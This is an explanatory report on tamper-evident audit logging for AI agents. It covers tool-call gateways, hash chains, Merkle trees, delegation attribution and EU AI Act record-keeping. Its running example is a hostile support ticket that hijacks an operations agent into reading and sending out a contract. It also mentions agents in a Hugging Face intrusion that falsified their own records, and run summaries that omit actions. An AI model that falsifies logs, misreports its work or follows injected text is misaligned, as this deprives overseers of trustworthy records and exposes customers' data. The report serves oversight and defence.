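If the operations agent wrote these records itself, a hijacked run could falsify them, and some agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified records even without an attacker. A separate program should therefore write the log.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, describe a gateway that does this. It sits between the agent and its tools and handles each call as follows:

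1. The gateway intercepts the agent's request to a tool.
2. It identifies the agent and the person behind the task, and attaches an identifier for the delegation, meaning the authority that person gave the agent.
3. It translates the tool's own command into a common term such as "read", "write" or "share".
4. It adds an entry with the result to the log.

If the gateway can't find a delegation, it marks the entry as unbound so an investigator doesn't mistake missing information for work that nobody delegated. It also separates what it observed from what the agent reported. When the two conflict, the gateway's observation takes priority, and the conflict can go into the log as a warning sign.

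The gateway needs permission to add log entries, but the agent's identity should have no write access to the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend isolating agents and giving them no write access to logs. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed and approved it. In their update agent scenario, either measure would have prevented the insider from getting the firewall logs deleted with a casual instruction.

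A call that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry in the gateway's log. If CloudTrail has an entry for that call, the mismatch points to a stolen key or a tool that nobody connected to the gateway.

### Hash chains

Keeping the agent out of the log doesn't stop an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, from editing it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Like the proposed proofs for delegation chains, it uses a hash function, H, to make short fingerprints. Each record's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

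hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h₀. With made-up and much shortened fingerprints, three records from run 14 would look like this:

| Record | Calculation | Stored fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| r₁: reads ticket 27 | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁) | 4b9e |
| r₂: reads contract 0381 | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂) | c27a |
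| r₃: sends contract 0381 | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃) | 81f3 |

If an intruder changes r₂ to "reads contract 0112", an auditor who repeats the calculation gets a different fingerprint, say e605, which doesn't match c27a. If the intruder also replaces c27a with e605, the calculation for h₃ no longer gives 81f3.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach, or sign it with a key the intruder doesn't have. The copy also protects the end of the chain. If someone deletes r₃, the first two records still match each other, and the company can detect the deletion only from its separate copy of 81f3.

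Nian and colleagues rank logs on a four-level scale:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no fingerprints link them.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: digital signatures also let an outsider check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

A company can't reach the higher levels after the fact. If it signs an ordinary log on Monday, the signature is no evidence that the log wasn't edited on Sunday.

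### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to use when an auditor wants to check one record, because the auditor has to recalculate the fingerprints from that record to the latest one. A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four records, the company first calculates a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃) and d = H(r₄), and then:

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

The company gives the auditor a trusted copy of the root. To prove later that r₂ is in the log, the company supplies r₂ and two fingerprints, a and H(c ‖ d). The auditor calculates b from r₂, joins it to a, hashes the result, joins that to H(c ‖ d), and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root, r₂ was in the log.

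The number of fingerprints in the proof grows by one each time the number of records doubles. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions after the July intrusion. That is less than 2¹⁵ (32,768), so proving that one of them was in a log would take at most 15 fingerprints, or 480 bytes with a common hash function that produces 32-byte fingerprints. The auditor doesn't have to see the other records, so a company can show a customer one entry without revealing everyone else's.

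Hash chains and Merkle trees can reveal later changes, but they don't prove that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it. If a fault made the gateway record run 13 instead of run 14, the chain would preserve the mistake. Hash chains and Merkle trees also can't show that the log is complete, because a call that never reached the gateway doesn't break any link. Comparing the log with CloudTrail is a better test for both problems.

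### Why ordinary logs can't separate two tasks

Suppose a salesperson asks the operations agent to send out renewal contracts while the engineer's ticket run is still going. The two tasks use the same tools, and the log shows that the agent read a contract at 02:14. Because both tasks were active then, an investigator can't tell from the time alone which one the agent read the contract for.

Mishra and Sharad prove that more analysis of the log can't solve this. A conventional log records events, their details, and which events triggered others, but not which delegation each event belongs to. If the contract belonged to the salesperson's task instead of the engineer's, the log would be exactly the same, so no method that uses only the log can tell the two cases apart. The proof is short because its main assumption is that the log lacks this information. In practice, it means the company has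 to record the delegation when the agent acts.

Logs need a delegation identifier even when they have trace identifiers. Traces follow cause and effect, so an agent that retries a failed step or works in several tools at once may create many separate traces for one task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise quarterly sales. The agent reads a spreadsheet, searches a customer database, writes a memo and posts it to a finance channel. The four log entries are spread over several traces but have the same delegation identifier. If an agent hands work to another, the new delegation can include a reference to its parent, so an investigator can collect everything done under the original one.

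The design requires only seven fields: the time, an event number, the delegation, the person, the agent, the tool and the type of action. The resource name is optional, so a log could meet the minimum without showing which contract the agent had read. The gateway also ignores prompts and file contents, so its records would not include the text of ticket 27. A company that wants to find the cause needs to log resource names, prompts and file contents as well.

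Mishra and Sharad tested three conventional methods of grouping events in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. One used the trace identifier, another used time, and the third combined both with the user, agent and tool. In the table, the first number is median recall, the share of a delegation's events that the method put in the same group. The second is the median number of groupings that the available evidence allowed.

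| Simulated work | Trace identifiers | Time windows | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel tasks in several tools | 0.06; 1 | 1; 169 | 1; 1,543 |
| Several cooperating agents | 1; 1 | 1; 10,856 | 1; 107,718 |
| Work with many retries | 0.04; 1 | 1; 130 | 1; 1,107 |

Trace identifiers gave a single definite grouping, but for two kinds of work it left out almost all the events. The other methods found nearly all the events but left a huge number of possible groupings. Their recall is less impressive than it looks, because putting every event in the log into one group would also score 1. The paper doesn't report how many unrelated events each group contained. Its text and results table also differ on which method produced some of the figures, and the numbers above follow the table.

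The gateway's perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the gateway writes the correct delegation into each event it handles. The score covers only those events, and the simulation routed just 80% of tool calls through the gateway. The overhead measured in a small test with real tool calls is more informative. The gateway increased each log entry from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Investigators needed one to three operations to answer a typical question, compared with six to 14 without the gateway, though the queries took about as long to run.

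### Measuring how much of the chain a log recovers

Nian and colleagues set out five requirements for a log that can support a conclusion about what an agent did. Each can fail separately in the contract case:

| Requirement | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The entry shows a file read but not which file |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a rule blocked |
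| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The entry names the storage tool but not the run |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator could have edited it |

They propose two measurements for responsibility. Attribution Completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log recovers the whole chain, from the program that carried out the action back to the person who started the work. Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of links recovered, counting from the program and stopping at the first gap.

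Suppose run 14 took four relevant actions, including a search that it handed to another agent:

| Action | True chain | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 27 | Ticket tool, run 14, engineer | 3 of 3 |
| Read contract 0381 | Storage tool, run 14, engineer | 3 of 3 |
| Search old files | Search tool, search agent, run 14, engineer | 2 of 4 |
| Send contract 0381 | Mail tool, run 14, engineer | 1 of 3 |

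The log recovers two of the four chains completely, so Attribution Completeness is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Attribution Chain Depth is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25. The depth means little without the true average chain length, 3.25 here, because a system with longer chains can score higher while losing more of them. If the mail log had recorded the engineer but not run 14, the action in it would still count as one link, because the gap comes straight after the tool.

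Both measurements require the true chain of authority, which an investigator of a real theft doesn't have. So they are most useful in a rehearsal, where the company knows who delegated what and can check how much of the chain its log recovers. Even recovering the chain perfectly wouldn't identify the ticket, because the ticket's author isn't part of it.

### What the tests of "Auditable Agents" found

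To support their argument, Nian and colleagues separately tested what a company can do before, during and after an agent's work. For the pre-deployment test, a scanner flagged 617 security problems, 269 of them critical, in the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. Nearly two thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not directly measure logging, and the raw count probably overstates the number of real flaws. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, it automatically dismissed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

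Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records every decision in a signed hash chain. In the test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is very little next to the one to 30 seconds that a model may take to respond. The measurement of the delay is convincing, but the result on attacks is weaker. The researchers chose the 48 attacks, and even if these had been a random sample of real ones, blocking them all would be compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. Aegis also records the immediate agent and session more reliably than the earlier links in the chain of delegation.

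The last test covered missing logs. The researchers slightly adjusted each agent's word choices so that someone with a secret key could later tell which agent had written which part of a text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 22% to 24%, while the alternatives scored 4% or less. The method might help establish which agent wrote a misleading report, but it can't show which agent read a contract, because reading produces no text.

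The same group built all the tools in these tests and has not yet fully audited a working system. The results show that it is practical for a company to record an agent's calls and protect the records, but not how often an investigator would reach the right conclusion from them.

### Authority is not intention

A delegation identifier, like the engineer's name in a token, shows whose authority the agent used but doesn't prove that the person intended the action. Mishra and Sharad accept that if hostile text causes an agent to act, their gateway will attribute the action to the delegation active at the time. It would therefore correctly assign the reading of contract 0381 to D-212, even though the engineer never asked for the contract.

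One proposed check is to look for a change in what an agent does under one delegation, such as the first time it shares something outside the company without a new approval. This would flag the theft, but it would also flag every run in which the agent sent a document to a customer who had asked for it, so a person would still have to work out the reason for each flagged run.

Checking actions against written rules doesn't establish intention either. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes turning legal and company rules into automatic checks that each leave a record. In a simulated purchasing task, the system carried out no forbidden actions when its checks were exact. But Besanson warns that if a rule overlooks a kind of harm, the system will be "auditable against the wrong specification". If the company's rule allows triage runs to send files to people who write in, an audit will find that run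 14 complied.

### What detailed logs cost

Short records of tool calls take little storage. An agent that made five calls a second would produce about 254 megabytes a day at 588 bytes per record. Transcripts are a larger problem because a model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step, so a log that saves every input in full repeats the earlier text. If each of 100 steps adds the same amount of text, the log will contain about 50 times as much as the final conversation. The company can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its fingerprint.

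Privacy is harder to deal with, because a full transcript contains customers' tickets and contracts. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such logs can conflict with data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, but they don't work out a solution. Leaving out the text, as the gateway does, avoids most of the problem but loses the evidence about the cause.

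As a compromise, the company could put only each ticket's fingerprint in the permanent log and keep the text in a separate store with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date. Deleting the text wouldn't break the hash chain. If somebody later produced a copy of the ticket, the fingerprint would show whether the agent had read the same text, but nobody could recover the text from the fingerprint alone. The company should also add a random value to each text before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint.

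Logs can also capture passwords and keys that appear in tickets or tool results. The gateway has to remove these secrets before it hashes the record, because removing them later breaks the hash chain. If a secret still reaches the log, the company should replace it at its source rather than edit the log.

The company has to decide whether to keep the model's written reasoning. It helps tracing methods such as AgentTracer, but it may not reflect what caused the model's output. If the company keeps the reasoning, the log should label it as supplied by the agent and separate it from the calls that the gateway observed.

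### What the six agencies advise

The six agencies recommend detailed logging by default. Organisations should record each tool an agent uses, the information it retrieves, and the results in a form people can read. Organisations should also keep a unified log of exchanges between agents and record any change to an agent's identity or privileges. Logging what an agent retrieved is the most useful of these measures for finding a hostile ticket, because neither CloudTrail nor a minimal gateway record contains that information.

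The agencies also want several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, which could expose a run whose summary left out the contract. They suggest combining automated analysis with human review and storing logs in ways that limit volume without losing important information. They don't rank these measures or say how long organisations should keep the records. A small company that can't do everything would get most of the benefit from logging file reads, recording each run's inputs and denying the agent access to the log.

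### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and major unplanned changes, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring its operation.

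The duty doesn't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the first deadline was to be 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. The current dates are in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| High-risk systems | Duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety parts of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

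A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt from the duty unless its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

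The operations agent would probably not count as high-risk, because sorting support tickets isn't one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. An agent that ran critical digital infrastructure might qualify as a safety component, but the rules published in the Official Journal of the European Union now exclude systems that only provide automation, efficiency or user assistance. Many agents with broad access to a company's cloud could therefore fall outside the logging duty.

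appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* points out that the Act doesn't generally specify which data to record, even for high-risk systems. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no equivalent list requiring an agent's log to record the run, the delegation or the text the agent had read. It also doesn't require a hash chain or forbid the agent from writing its own log.

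Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, one company's unfinished compliance notes, gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Six months would have covered the 83 days before OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach. It might not cover an intrusion like the one at Salesloft, where the thief entered in March and the company did not report the break-in until September.

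### Who is answerable

A provider could comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act and still leave it unclear who should answer for an agent's action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical system logs miss failures in how people and AI systems divide their roles, delegate work and exercise oversight. In the contract case, a log might record every tool call without showing whether anyone was responsible for checking what the triage runs sent out.

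At least four parties besides the thief could bear some responsibility for the theft: the engineer who scheduled the run, the manager who approved its permissions, the company that deployed the agent, and the supplier of a model that followed the hostile ticket. Logs can show what each of them did. The record-keeping rules divide the duty to keep logs between providers and deployers, but don't set out who is to blame for a hijacking. The six agencies tell organisations to use their own policies to define legal accountability and assign responsibility for errors, without specifying who should be responsible.

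A company's policy can't bind outsiders, though. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. The deploying organisation has less power over the controls in each successive setting. If run 14 had passed contract 0381 to a supplier's agent, the company could order its own staff to produce their logs, but it would need an agreement with the supplier or a court order to see the supplier's logs.
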